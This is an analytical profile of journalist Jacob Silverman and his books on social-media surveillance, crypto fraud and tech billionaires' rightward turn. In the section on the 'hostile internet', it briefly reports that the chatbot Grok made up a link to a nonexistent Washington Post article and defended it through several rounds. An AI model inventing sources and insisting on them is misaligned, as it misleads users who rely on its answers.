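# Jacob Silverman: journalist and critic of Silicon Valley power

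## His career and his first book, Terms of Service

Jacob Silverman is an American journalist who writes about the technology industry and the people who own it. He is a reporter for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the network behind the Panama Papers, the 2016 reports on offshore companies and their hidden owners. His books are *Terms of Service* (2015), about social media; *Easy Money* (2023), about cryptocurrency, written with the actor Ben McKenzie; and *Gilded Rage* (2025), about the rightward turn of Silicon Valley's billionaires. He started out as a book critic, and a quarrel over book reviews led him to write about technology.

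### From book reviews to investigations

An undated early biography at the literary magazine Virginia Quarterly Review lists Silverman as a contributing online editor with work in the New York Times Book Review, the Los Angeles Times and the Christian Science Monitor. On August 3, 2012, Slate published his essay "Against Enthusiasm". Books+Publishing's *On the epidemic of niceness in online book culture* (2012) summarized his complaint that book people on Twitter and blogs had formed a "mutual admiration society" in which nobody dared dissent.

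Salon published two rebuttals to Silverman within two weeks. *Twitter isn’t killing books* (2012), by a reviewer who was then working on a mixed review of a first novel, denied that online book culture was too enthusiastic or that it was killing criticism. *The case for positive book reviews* (2012) attributed the complaint to misguided nostalgia and argued that nobody needs middling reviews of mediocre books. By September, Silverman was a guest on the literary podcast Three Percent (2012), whose hosts introduced him as a freelance book critic.

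Readers also criticized the essay for paying more attention to women writers than to men. Silverman later told Alex Shephard and Michael Schapira, in an interview for the literary site Full Stop, that he had probably been careless and felt bad about it. He had meant to write about self-promotion, advertising and the pressure on writers to turn themselves into brands. That larger subject became the basis for *Terms of Service*. Because of the criticism, he also made a point of examining in the book how viral mockery affects women and minorities.

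After the book, Silverman worked for a time for the kind of people he now reports on. In the interview *Gilded Rage*, he told the economist Paul Krugman (2025) that he was doing corporate ghostwriting around early 2019 when someone suggested a job at the biotech company founded by Vivek Ramaswamy, who later ran for president as a Republican. The company had little for Silverman to do, and he did not last long. He said he learned little about the company but something about a world of very ambitious and very well-connected people. These jobs gave him limited inside knowledge, and he does not claim more, but he did observe while ghostwriting for the wealthy that they want to be known for things they are not yet known for.

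His publisher describes him as a contributing editor at The New Republic and The Baffler. He also wrote eight articles for The Nation between December 2022 and July 2024. Four are about crypto, including three about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed exchange FTX. The other four show the direction his work was taking: a feature on the video platform Rumble and its place in pro-Trump media (July 2023), a piece on Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI (November 2023), one on the investor Jeffrey Yass and the forced sale of TikTok (March 2024), and "It's Official: Silicon Valley Is Fully MAGA-Pilled" (July 2024).

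ICIJ's profile of Silverman gives no starting date. He probably joined between October 2025, when he was still working as an independent journalist, and August 31, 2026, when he and Spencer Woodman published what seems to be his earliest article there, *Crypto giant Tether promised careful vetting*. The article is based on internal records of who bought tokens directly from the crypto company Tether, a very different kind of work from essays about how people behave on Twitter.

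### How a free network makes its money

Harper published *Terms of Service* in March 2015. Silverman opens the book by saying that communication "has become synonymous with surveillance". He defines social media broadly, including Uber and Airbnb as well as Facebook and Twitter (Shelf Awareness, *Terms of Service*, 2015).

Venture capitalists who back a young social network expect huge returns, so the company has to grow very large. The main way to do that is to charge nothing and gather data on everyone who visits. In an interview for Salon's *Facebook’s power is to sort what people see and to screen information*, Silverman gives the example of the blogging site Tumblr, whose chief executive swore off advertising forever in 2010 but was seeking advertisers by 2013.

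A social media company that depends on advertising needs users to come back often and reveal a lot about themselves. Users have their own reasons to do both, since they have to post frequently to be visible, and being personal and confessional helps. Likes and hearts arrive immediately, so people learn which kinds of post earn them and write more of those. Lukewarm posts do badly. Silverman thinks this is why the social web swings between advertising-style cheer and loud outrage. The niceness he had complained about in 2012 was a local example of that cheer.

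Facebook records what people post, browse, upload and play, and uses the record to choose the ads and sponsored posts they see. Sometimes it also turns a user's own posts into ads. If someone posts about going to the latest *Fast & Furious* film, the studio can pay Facebook to show that post to the person's friends as an ad.

To explain why data collection keeps growing, Silverman turns to an old advertising joke about the executive who knows that half the ads work but not which half. Unlike a magazine publisher, a website owner can try to find out, and can always try harder, because there is always a more detailed profile to build and a more relevant ad to sell. Silverman told Shephard and Schapira that he agrees with critics who call advertising the original sin of the social web. He added that many of the industry's measurements are broken and that plenty of ads play to bots or out of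 sight at the bottom of a page. These flaws do little harm to his argument, because companies will go on collecting data as long as advertisers believe it will give them precision, whether or not it ever does.

### Consent, serfdom and the "myth of privacy"

Users agreed to the terms and get something for their data, so Salon's interviewer asked Silverman how this differs from any other trade. He answered that users can't see what they are trading. They don't know what data a company collects, where or for how long it keeps the data, or who buys it, and they can't control how long it is kept. He noted that lenders were already using social media data to make loans.

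In *Will privacy survive a Digital Age of corporate surveillance?*, Selinger asked him about a harder case, that of a user who roughly understands how the surveillance works, doubts that the ads have any effect, and concludes that free and useful services are worth it. Silverman replied that such a person ignores the effects on others, especially marginalized people, and also underestimates the risk to himself, because nobody can weigh uses of data that do not exist yet. Social Security numbers and credit scores began with limited purposes and came to be used much more widely. He expected insurers to expand their use of data in the same way, toward something like Uber's surge pricing based on live health data.

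The point about other people is the strongest. It would hold even if every user read and understood the terms, since nobody can click "agree" on behalf of a stranger. The point about opacity is weaker on its own, because clearer terms might fix the problem.

Reviewers picked up the phrase "digital serfdom". The Publishers Weekly review of *Terms of Service* lists it among the book's themes, and the bookseller Powell's reprints a line from The Washington Post's review that calls the appeal to escape it too compelling to ignore. The idea depends on treating posting as labor. Silverman writes that using Twitter or Facebook is work because people produce words there and the company sells ads against them. Users fill a company's pages as serfs worked a lord's land, on a web that Silverman describes as a "clutch of corporate fiefdoms".

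Unlike social media users, serfs could not leave. Silverman's reply is that the network effect makes it hard to stay out, because the more people join, the more others miss, such as birthdays and friends' big news. That loss is real, but it falls short of bondage. He came close to admitting this when Salon's interviewer asked whether social media should count as a public utility. He said no, because he didn't think anyone really needed it the way people need utilities. That view is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the serf metaphor.

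Despite the title of one chapter, "The Myth of Privacy", Silverman does not think privacy is dead, and he told Selinger that people who say it is are posturing. He calls privacy a collective good, with a social and political importance that the argument "I have nothing to hide" leaves out entirely. He also criticizes how Facebook's leaders talked about openness and "authentic" users. In practice, he said, authenticity usually meant using one's legal name online, which also made the data easier to turn into money.

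After Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, technology companies began to present themselves as the public's protectors against the government. Silverman thought the choice between the two was false, because officials want the data that companies have already gathered. As long as a company keeps collecting data, officials will have something to ask for, however good its encryption.

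### Remedies

Silverman wrote a chapter of solutions, although he did not want to. He told Shephard and Schapira that he was tired of "solutionism", the habit of treating every social problem as something a simple tool can fix, and of nonfiction books that end with a list of fixes.

Some of his advice is for individuals. He tells readers not to do the platform's job by adding locations to tweets, checking in anywhere or tagging brands. He also tells them to turn off notifications and remove apps they no longer use. He is fond of small acts of sabotage too, such as using a browser extension that removes every number from Facebook, so that the user can't see how many likes anything has.

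Silverman's larger proposals involve changing the law. *Terms of Service* calls for a digital bill of rights. In the Salon interview, he said legislation should give people the right to know what companies collect about them and to have it deleted. It should also require the government to get a warrant before reading anyone's email, and end its power to conduct dragnet surveillance. He favored treating internet access, but not social media, as a public utility. He also imagined a smaller Tumblr whose users paid ten dollars a year, and pointed to Wikipedia as proof that a huge website can run as a nonprofit.

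Part of this has since become law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave people the right to access and delete their personal data in 2018, and a California law gave similar rights from 2020. Advertising based on personal data continued under both laws. That fits Silverman's diagnosis better than his remedy, because if the problem is how the companies earn their money, a right to inspect and delete one's own data does not fix it.

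Silverman's proposals were bolder when they went beyond the internet. When health insurers began to offer rates in exchange for data from Fitbit exercise trackers, he called for universal health care, which would leave insurers with nothing to price, rather than the more obvious remedy of privacy rules for that data. "The solutions to our problems are political, not technological," he said. This is the clearest statement of his position, and it explains why his later work deals much more with money and politics than with software.

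### Reception

Reviews of *Terms of Service* were mostly warm. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star and called it "intelligent, provocative and illuminating". Pacific Standard's *The Internet's Terms of Service* described it as measured, and Publishers Weekly's reviewer thought Silverman was an optimist at heart because of his policy proposals.

Salon's interviewer also liked the book but described it as "less an argument than a tour", which has some truth to it. Wayne State University's library record lists 429 pages, with chapters ranging from "Engineered to like" and "Pics or it didn't happen" to "Churnalism and the problem of social news". The book does have an argument, but Silverman made it more plainly in later interviews, when he had to defend it in a few sentences.

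Steve Donoghue gave the book its most hostile reading, in Open Letters Monthly's *Press Enter*. He objects to Silverman's use of the word "we". When Silverman asks who hasn't stopped an activity midway so that a friend could post about it, Donoghue answers that he hasn't, and neither have many Facebook lovers he knows. In his view, Silverman belongs to a small group of compulsive users and mistakes their problem for a widespread one. The book offers some support for this criticism. Silverman admits to scrolling in bed and in the grocery line until he has forgotten how to be bored. One of his main cases is David Roberts, a climate reporter who took a year off for a "digital detox" but kept his cell phone, his email and his online word game.

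Donoghue also remarked that most people on Earth had no online life at all, which was fair in 2015 but no longer is. He makes a better point about self-control. Silverman writes of losing control "over our data, our privacy, our self-control", and Donoghue replies that companies can take the data and the privacy but that people have to surrender their self-control themselves. This seems right about the grocery line, but it works less well for someone whose employer expects an answer at ten at night. Silverman came to explain digital detox in similar terms, telling Shephard and Schapira that many people who think they suffer from too much information are suffering from overwork. Donoghue's review does little to weaken the parts of *Terms of Service* about data collection, but it does undermine the parts about what social media does to everyone's character, or at least shows that they need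 better evidence than the habits of writers.

### The "hostile internet"

Ten years later Silverman returned to the subject in *The last bits of fellowship and ingenuity on the web* (2025), an essay for the Financial Times's weekend magazine. He starts with the common complaint that ordinary online products have got worse, with poorer search results and clumsier apps. When he opens Audible's website, he finds many audiobooks for sale but no button to resume the one he was listening to that day.

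Other writers had offered names for parts of this. Cory Doctorow's "enshittification" describes platforms that attract users, exploit them and then decay. Max Read had written about "slop", the low-quality AI-generated material that people churn out to collect advertising money. Silverman wants a term for all of it and borrows one from architecture. Designers of "hostile" public spaces leave out benches so that homeless people cannot sleep there. His model is New York's Moynihan Train Hall, which opened in 2021 at a cost of $1.6 billion, with shops, cameras, giant advertising screens and almost nowhere to sit. The "hostile internet" is likewise a place that its owners designed to get certain responses out of people rather than to make them comfortable.

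Most of Silverman's evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, big advertisers left. By late 2023 Silverman's feed was full of ads for crypto frauds, CBD gummies and a Saudi government building project, and he began to keep a tally of the bogus ones. X then pressed ordinary users to promote their own posts, which took a few clicks and a few hundred dollars. By the spring of 2025, many of the ads he saw weren't selling anything, and some were rambling messages from people who appeared to be in serious mental distress.

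In *Terms of Service* (2015), Silverman feared that advertisers would come to know people too well, but the ads he later saw on X seemed meant for nobody. His essay about them counts against the expectation that targeting would only get more precise. It still supports his earlier claim that whoever pays for a service decides what it is like to use, since X changed when its paying customers did.

The user's place has also changed. The digital serf of 2015 at least produced something the platforms wanted. In the 2025 essay, Silverman argues that human writing is losing its value, except as raw material for AI companies, while software fills the feeds and bots "watch" the ads. He calls the people who remain "superfluous placeholders". If he is right, his old advice to users not to do the platform's job has lost much of its force, because the platform can do the job without them.

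It is unclear how much of this applies beyond X. X had lost its main advertisers and most large platforms had not, so one man's feed there is a poor sample of the internet, and Donoghue's complaint about "we" applies again. The essay's example of a chatbot's false answer is similarly limited. Silverman asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, how many Americans used WeChat in August 2020. Grok produced a link to a Washington Post article that did not exist and defended the link through several rounds before backing down. But it had no live web access to check the link, so the exchange is weak evidence about chatbots that have such access.

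Silverman asks whether the internet can again become a place where people talk sensibly to each other, and says he isn't sure. He includes no chapter of remedies this time.

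## Cryptocurrency as fraud: Easy Money and later reporting

Some of the bogus ads that Silverman tallied on X were for crypto, which he had been writing about since 2021. In June of that year, Donald Trump told Fox Business that Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, "just seems like a scam". Silverman agreed in the *New Republic* article "Even Donald Trump Knows Bitcoin Is a Scam". He argued that a currency with no state behind it would free nobody, because its biggest holders and exchange owners would dominate the market instead. Ben McKenzie, who starred in the television series *The O.C.*, liked the article enough to write to Silverman. By late 2024, Trump was promoting his own crypto token, and Silverman was soon investigating who bought it.

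### An actor and a journalist

McKenzie has an economics degree. A friend who had once steered him into a disastrous stock was urging him to buy Bitcoin. In August 2021 he proposed that he and Silverman work together. In TIME's *Why The O.C.'s Ben McKenzie Became a Face of the Anti-Crypto Movement*, he says that as a "mid-level celebrity and econ dork" he could get attention and explain economic ideas simply. Silverman knew how to write a book, which McKenzie did not.

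Silverman and McKenzie began with articles, partly as research and partly to prove that they could do it. The first was *Celebrity Crypto Shilling Is a Moral Disaster*, published in Slate in October 2021 and written in the first person as McKenzie. More followed in The Washington Post, The Intercept and The New Republic, according to Kaplan's *How Ben McKenzie Went From The O.C. to Crypto’s Biggest Enemy*.

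Abrams published *Easy Money* in July 2023, crediting it to McKenzie "with" Silverman. McKenzie narrates in the first person, but the two went to El Salvador together and, as The New Statesman noted, interviewed crypto traders together. It is therefore hard to know which of them came up with a given argument. Silverman's suspicion of fraud was his own, though, since he had already compared Bitcoin to multilevel marketing in the 2021 article.

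### The case against crypto

A cryptocurrency is a digital token. A network of computers records who owns it in a shared ledger called a blockchain. An exchange is a company where customers buy, sell and usually store these tokens. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to hold its price steady, usually at one dollar, by keeping reserves.

The book's first premise is that a coin has no earnings or asset behind it. A share is a claim on a company's profits. A coin is a claim on nothing, so its owner can gain only if somebody later pays more for it. McKenzie calls this a zero-sum game, like poker, because every dollar one player takes out is a dollar that another put in. (After fees and electricity, the players as a group get back less than they paid.)

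McKenzie also argues that cryptocurrency fails as money. In *Testimony of Mr. Ben McKenzie Schenkkan* (2022), he told the Senate Banking Committee that Bitcoin can process five to seven transactions a second, while Visa can handle tens of thousands, and that Bitcoin's price swings too much for anyone to budget in it. El Salvador had made Bitcoin legal tender, but by the government's own figures, less than 2% of remittances went through the official crypto app.

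The next premise is that outsiders can't trust the prices. Most trading took place on lightly regulated overseas exchanges, where "wash trading", in which the same party buys and sells to fake demand, was common. In *Ben McKenzie on Crypto and the ‘Golden Age of Fraud’*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, McKenzie cites an academic survey that put wash trading at 70% on unregulated exchanges. Traders there mostly pay with Tether, the largest stablecoin. Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to the exchange FTX, reportedly bought about $36.7 billion of Tether's coins, and McKenzie asks where it got the dollars. That is a good question but weak evidence, because a firm that repeatedly buys coins and cashes them in can buy far more in total than its own capital would cover at once.

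McKenzie relies heavily on an estimate from Alex Mashinsky, the head of the crypto lender Celsius. Asked in March 2022 how much real money was in crypto, Mashinsky told him 10 to 15 percent and called the rest speculation. The market was then worth about $1.8 trillion on paper, so his estimate implies $180 billion to $270 billion of real money. On the podcast, the host Joe Weisenthal objected that a person with a $26,000 bitcoin could sell it for that amount. McKenzie conceded that a small holder on a proper exchange probably could. The gap alone does not show fraud, since a company's shares can also be worth more in total than people paid for them, but it does mean that most holders could not sell at the quoted price if they all tried at once.

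Finally, promoters bring in people who cannot judge the risk. The Slate article's main example is Kim Kardashian, who advertised a month-old token called Ethereum Max to 251 million Instagram followers. A survey found that up to 21% of American adults had seen the ad. The token's price surged in the weeks before the ad and plummeted afterwards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, later fined her $1.26 million.

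McKenzie concludes that crypto works like gambling, and he told the Senate that it was the largest Ponzi scheme in history. The gambling claim follows if coins have no other use. The Ponzi claim needs more support, because in a Ponzi scheme an organizer pays earlier investors with later investors' money and lies about where it came from, and Bitcoin has no organizer. Critics have to prove fraud against particular companies.

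### FTX and the Bankman-Fried interview

FTX is the clearest such case. The exchange issued its own token, FTT, and its sister company Alameda held a great deal of it. Suppose an exchange creates 100 million tokens and sells one million of them for $20 each. It has taken in $20 million, but at that price all 100 million are worth $2 billion on paper, and a sister company can borrow real money against the unsold tokens. The arrangement fails when somebody tries to sell a lot of the tokens.

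In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Binance, the largest exchange, held a large amount of FTT from selling its early stake in FTX, and its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said it would sell the tokens. FTT's price collapsed, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had been using their deposits. On November 11, FTX and about 130 related entities filed for bankruptcy, as Jennifer Schulp of the Cato Institute told the same Senate hearing.

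McKenzie and Silverman had interviewed FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in a Manhattan hotel that July. McKenzie asked him to name one crypto company that did anything useful. Bankman-Fried first offered remittances, the money migrants send home, and McKenzie, just back from El Salvador, told him that was nonsense. Bankman-Fried then named Solana, a blockchain that had repeatedly stopped working and whose token he owned in large amounts. He put his charitable giving at $50 million to $100 million, but when McKenzie asked how much he had given to politicians, he froze and would not say.

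The crypto news site DL News found the interviews with Bankman-Fried and Mashinsky especially insightful. Both took place shortly before the men's companies failed. The Bankman-Fried interview showed that the most admired man in crypto could not explain what crypto was for. But the head of a solvent exchange could have had the same difficulty, and the interview produced no evidence that customers' money was missing.

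### What the critics got right

Kirkus Reviews called *Easy Money* "well-reasoned, occasionally shrill". The harshest review was Breitman (2023), *Ben McKenzie needs a hug*, a Fortune commentary that called the book ill-informed. Kathleen Breitman cofounded Tezos, a blockchain with its own token, so she had a stake in the dispute. She disputes McKenzie's accounts of crypto wallets, smart contracts and federal deposit insurance. If she is right, those errors make him a less reliable guide, but the book's argument does not depend on them. She also accepts much of that argument, including that experienced traders fleece beginners and that exchanges are full of conflicts of interest.

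Her more damaging point is that McKenzie insists crypto has no use while describing people who use it to get money out of authoritarian countries and war zones. He admitted on Odd Lots that it helps people evade capital controls, for good or ill. If enough people want to do that, a coin can keep some value without earning anything, as gold does. A coin with no earnings is speculative, but its price won't necessarily fall to zero.

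Breitman added that a court had just upended McKenzie's claim that most coins are unregistered securities. In fact, the judge in that case, which the SEC brought against Ripple, found that Ripple's direct sales to institutions broke securities law but its sales on exchanges did not. Breitman also thought the warning came too late and should have been published in July 2022. That is unfair to McKenzie and Silverman, who had published theirs in Slate nine months before that date.

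Two journalists whom TIME described as more sympathetic to crypto questioned the pair's motives. Brady Dale of Axios wrote that they knew their conclusion before they did any reporting. McKenzie replied that they had known crypto was one of the biggest frauds in history and then found out that it was, which more or less concedes the point. But in The Ringer's *Ben McKenzie Has a New Role as a Crypto Skeptic* (2023), he said he had started out much more uncertain. Daniel Kuhn of CoinDesk called him a hypocrite for having bet $250,000 on a fall in crypto. McKenzie disclosed the bet, and by Breitman's account he lost over $200,000 in the market. The loss is also awkward for him because he correctly predicted a crash but not its timing.

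Central Banking's *Book notes* said *Easy Money* "offers little on how to control" the people it exposes, a criticism that has held up. In his Senate testimony, McKenzie mainly proposed that the SEC, the Justice Department and other agencies enforce existing law, which depends on the government being willing to do so.

### From Bankman-Fried to the Trump family

Silverman also covered FTX without McKenzie. He hosted *The Naked Emperor*, a podcast about Bankman-Fried's rise and fall that was the first season of CBC's series *Understood*. CBC's *The Making of Musk* feed dates the first episode of *The Naked Emperor* to March 13, 2023, four months before the book came out. In *The Naked Emperor E4*, Silverman questions the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary about what checks he made before accepting a multimillion-dollar deal to endorse FTX.

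Breitman had suggested that McKenzie should have written with Dirty Bubble Media, a Twitter account that examined crypto companies' finances. In January 2024, Silverman and James Block, who ran the account, published an investigation in The Nation of a Colorado crypto scam.

His 2025 investigations for the magazine covered World Liberty Financial, the crypto company tied to the Trump family. It sells a token, WLFI, that lets holders vote on some company matters. At first, holders could not resell it. A Trump company receives 75% of the revenue from token sales.

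In June, *The Shady Financial Past of a Major Trump Crypto Investor* (Silverman, 2025) reported on Andrei Grachev, whose firm DWF Labs had bought $25 million of these tokens. Silverman obtained records showing that Grachev admitted to fraud in a Moscow court in 2015. Grachev and an accomplice had set up a fake shipping firm and used unwitting drivers to steal cargo, including a load of canned food. Grachev received a suspended three-year sentence. Silverman also suggested that a former business associate in Russia may be holding luxury cars and an apartment for him. The evidence for this is much thinner. It consists of property records in her name and a Porsche decorated with Deadpool, a superhero Grachev often posts about. Grachev did not respond to Silverman's questions, though he had told an interviewer that the tokens were a great investment.

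The next month, *Does Trump's Biggest Crypto Backer Really Exist?* (Silverman, 2025) examined Aqua 1 Foundation, an unknown company that had announced a $100 million purchase. Silverman found that its website had been registered only a month earlier, and could find no corporate registration. Blockchain records showed that a wallet in its name had sent $80 million in Tether's coins. He wrote that Aqua 1 could be a real Emirati company, but that it was "just as possible" that it was a front for foreigners seeking favors from Trump, though he had no evidence that the two were equally likely. Aqua 1 and its only named founder, "Dave Lee", did not reply, and World Liberty's spokesman acknowledged the questions without answering them.

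Silverman then identified Lee as David Li of Web3Port, a Hong Kong trading firm that several exchanges had banned after accusations of market manipulation. He cited matching biographies and a server that the two companies' websites shared. Lee called the reporting factually incorrect and Aqua 1 denied any ties to unrelated companies, but neither named an error, according to The Block's *World Liberty Financial’s $100 million investor Aqua 1 denies connection to Web3Port* (2025). Lee also said he had left an unnamed previous employer that year, which is consistent with both Silverman's identification of him and the denial of any current connection.

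That autumn, Reuters' *Inside the Trump family's global crypto cash machine* (2025) named another Aqua cofounder, Guren "Bobby" Zhou, a businessman under investigation in Britain for money laundering. So there were real people behind Aqua 1, and Silverman had been right to doubt that Lee was the only one.

Silverman told Krugman that World Liberty is a "drop box" for people who want to give money to Trump. Reuters gives this some support. It interviewed six foreign crypto entrepreneurs who had met Trump's sons, and five said they had sought the sons out because of their closeness to the president. But none of the more than a dozen people it spoke to about such meetings described an explicit offer of access or favors, and World Liberty's lawyer called the suggestion that investors wanted to get closer to Trump "a complete lie". Weiss (2026) later relayed a Wall Street Journal report that associates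 of an Abu Dhabi royal had agreed to put $500 million into the company four days before the inauguration. Silverman has established who some of the buyers are and why the public should worry about them, but not what, if anything, they received in return.

### How the thesis has fared

Criminal cases have supported *Easy Money*'s account of cryptocurrency as fraud. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. Mashinsky pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 12 years. Do Kwon, whose Luna token lost around $40 billion in value in a week in 2022, also pleaded guilty.

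The crypto market has since recovered. Bitcoin cost about $26,000 when McKenzie spoke to Odd Lots in June 2023, and in 2025 it passed $120,000. Tether, which the book treats as a threat to the whole system, was still in business in August 2026, when Silverman co-wrote ICIJ's article about it. A defender of the book's argument can reply that prices rise as long as new buyers arrive, and that the Bitcoin funds US regulators approved in 2024 brought in many more. That is true, but it also means that no price rise could count against the argument. Still, the recovery undermines the confidence that the system was about to collapse.

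The industry also won politically after becoming one of the largest donors in the 2024 election. The Justice Department disbanded its crypto enforcement team, and the SEC paused or dropped several major cases. In October 2025 Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Zhao, who had served nearly four months in prison after pleading guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. Binance had paid a $4.3 billion penalty. Earlier that year an Abu Dhabi state fund had used World Liberty's stablecoin to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance, a deal that could earn the Trumps millions in interest. Silverman called it troubling that Trump could so brazenly pardon someone he was already in business with. The White House said the Biden administration had damaged America's reputation for innovation, and lawyers for Zhao and Binance denied any link between the deal and a pardon.

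Congress passed a law in July 2025 that gave stablecoins a legal framework. The following May, the Senate was about to consider a broader bill that could be a major win for the industry, according to GBH's *Actor Ben McKenzie Warns of the Dangers of Crypto* (2026). McKenzie was then promoting *Everyone Is Lying to You for Money*, a documentary based on *Easy Money* that he directed and paid for himself. It opened in limited US release on April 17, 2026, according to Rotten Tomatoes. Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of crypto, reported in 2026 that SEC enforcement actions had fallen to a twenty-year low.

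Trump's own tokens have done badly for their buyers. WLFI reached 46 cents when trading opened in September 2025, but the figures White took from Trump's financial disclosure implied a price of about six cents by mid-2026. In an August 2026 report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Zach Everson calculated that investors in Trump's crypto products were down at least $4.7 billion, while Trump had made $1.4 billion. This is what *Easy Money* would predict for a coin with no earnings. But these tokens offered little besides the Trump name, so their fall is much weaker evidence about Bitcoin than about the tokens themselves.

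## Why tech billionaires moved right: Gilded Rage

Trump's change of mind about crypto is one episode in *Gilded Rage*, which Bloomsbury published in October 2025. The book is about the tech right, the founders and investors who came to back Trump or right-wing politics, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. Silverman thinks their turn to the right began before Joe Biden became president and that the industry did well under him, contrary to the common explanation that Biden's regulators drove them away from the Democrats. Silverman told the podcast WhoWhatWhy that they were mostly men who "did not like having their power challenged" for what they saw as the first time.

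### The California recalls

Silverman told Krugman that Sacks probably inspired the book. Sacks, a former PayPal executive turned venture capitalist, had once given money to Gavin Newsom's campaign for governor of California, according to Kirkus Reviews. In 2021 he backed a failed recall, a vote on whether to remove Newsom before his term ended. He also helped fund two successful recalls in San Francisco in 2022, which removed three school board members and the district attorney, Chesa Boudin, a progressive reformer. Sacks then said he wanted to use recalls across the country.

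Silverman profiled Sacks that year for The New Republic. Sacks declined to speak to him, so Silverman drew on Sacks's writings, media appearances, donations and professional network. Gil Durán, a journalist who later published a book about the tech right, called the profile "a formative read" in The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington*.

In Silverman's account, the recalls brought unusually large sums into local politics through groups such as Neighbors for a Better SF. The donors blamed progressives for drug use and homelessness, although centrist Democrats had often run the city. They singled out Boudin, even though violent crime fell while he was in office. Silverman admits that people were unhappy about property crime and car break-ins.

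He is less convincing on why the recalls won. They are better evidence of Sacks's aims than of his money's influence. A reviewer quoted on the review site Book Marks complains that Silverman too often sees "dark money and even darker elites" behind democratic decisions he dislikes, and that is fair here. About 55 percent of voters in a heavily Democratic city chose to remove Boudin, and more than two-thirds chose to remove each of the school board members. Silverman told WhoWhatWhy that Boudin had been in office for less than a year, but Boudin had served for almost two and a half years, long enough for voters to judge him without Sacks's help.

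### What Silverman thinks caused the turn

The oldest cause Silverman identifies is the tech industry's closeness to the security state. After the September 11 attacks, technology companies took part in mass surveillance, at first sometimes under coercion and later willingly. People moved back and forth between the Obama administration and companies such as Uber and Amazon. Silverman adds that Silicon Valley was making chips for Minuteman missiles long before it had a liberal reputation. This history helps explain why the industry's leaders felt at home with state power, but not why some of them became Republicans, since they had formed many of those ties under a Democratic president.

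Thiel, who cofounded PayPal and the data company Palantir, was on the right from the start. In 1995 he and Sacks published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism and campus politics. In Literary Hub's *Jacob Silverman on the Tech Bros' Gilded Rage*, Silverman says you could replace "multiculturalism" with "wokeism" throughout the book. In 2009 Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible.

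Silverman thinks Thiel and others believe a gifted few should rule, and he looks for signs of this in the projects they fund. Technology investors have put money into charter cities, privately run settlements with their own rules, such as Próspera on the Honduran island of Roatán. In California, investors including Andreessen bought about 60,000 acres of Solano County to build a new city through a project called California Forever, as Full Stop recounts. The company behind it also sued local landowners. But people can want a town with low taxes and few rules without wanting to abolish elections, and California Forever still needed approval from the county's voters. It withdrew its first ballot measure in 2024.

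In *The Making of Musk*, a four-part 2025 podcast in CBC's *Understood* series, Silverman looks for the roots of this elitism in southern Africa. Musk grew up in apartheid South Africa, which Silverman describes as a highly engineered society that revered its engineers. He thinks Musk came away believing that people like himself were entitled to reshape society. Sacks was also born in South Africa, and Thiel spent part of his childhood in what is now Namibia. The idea is plausible for Musk, who stayed until he was 17, but much weaker for Sacks, whose family moved to Tennessee when he was five. Musk's childhood also can't explain when he moved right, because by his own account he was still voting for Democrats in 2020.

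Press scrutiny also pushed tech billionaires to the right. Before 2016, reporters mostly admired the technology industry. After Trump's first victory, they began asking how Facebook had helped him and what the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done with the data of millions of users. Silverman told Krugman that men like Andreessen and Musk wanted to be celebrities as well as executives, and that unlike leaders in other industries, they never accepted this scrutiny as part of the job.

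Silverman puts more emphasis on low interest rates than most other accounts do, and the magazine Compact treats this as his main contribution. Central banks held rates near zero for most of the years after the 2008 financial crisis, so investors seeking better returns put money into venture funds. Founders raised billions for companies with doubtful prospects and took their fortunes as proof of their own importance. Then rates rose and money became scarce. Silverman writes that the industry "would have to bend government policy" instead of competing for customers, and that Trump was willing to sell it the policies it wanted.

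One of his examples is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. Sacks loudly demanded a rescue, and the government protected even deposits far above the insured limit. According to an unsigned summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, Silverman uses the episode to show that these men can keep denouncing the state while depending on it, as long as it protects their wealth. The end of cheap money is a good explanation for what happened in 2024, but it can't explain how the shift began, because the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, after the Newsom recall and the school board vote.

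The upheavals of 2020 fit those dates better. Musk called Covid restrictions fascist and defied the county by reopening Tesla's California factory, and the county backed down. The Black Lives Matter protests and the MeToo movement also reached into companies, where executives were used to deference. Silverman says the tech elites experienced all of this as a single progressive movement they did not recognize, and that they came to call all of it "woke". Andreessen began to talk about communists infiltrating the industry.

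Some of them were angry for personal reasons. After Musk's daughter came out as transgender and cut ties with him, he said that the "woke mind virus" had killed his child. Bill Ackman, a New York financier rather than a technology founder, complained that Harvard had turned his daughter into a Marxist. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much private hurt influenced these men, but Musk has offered this explanation himself.

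Silverman also thinks some of these men needed protection from the law. Musk, at least half joking, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would go to prison if Kamala Harris won, and Trump told a group of crypto investors that they had been "in so much trouble". Silverman also cites a telehealth company that Sacks had invested in, whose chief executive was arrested over its prescriptions for ADHD drugs. But investing in a company does not make someone a suspect, so the arrest is weak evidence of Sacks's motives. The argument is strongest for crypto, where the SEC was suing major companies.

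Finally, tech companies could make money from the government. Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril showed younger founders that they could build a business on military and intelligence contracts from the first day. Andreessen's firm sells the idea to investors as "American Dynamism". Silverman told the Phoenix Project, a San Francisco advocacy group, that a new generation of tech workers sees the war on terror as a business opportunity rather than a cautionary tale. Crypto companies showed how to buy influence. Their political fund, Fairshake, did so well in 2024 that AI investors set up a similar one.

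### The founders' own explanation

Andreessen supported Democrats for years and endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016. In July 2024 he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, explained on their podcast why they were backing Trump. They said they were voting on one issue, the future of startups, which they call "little tech".

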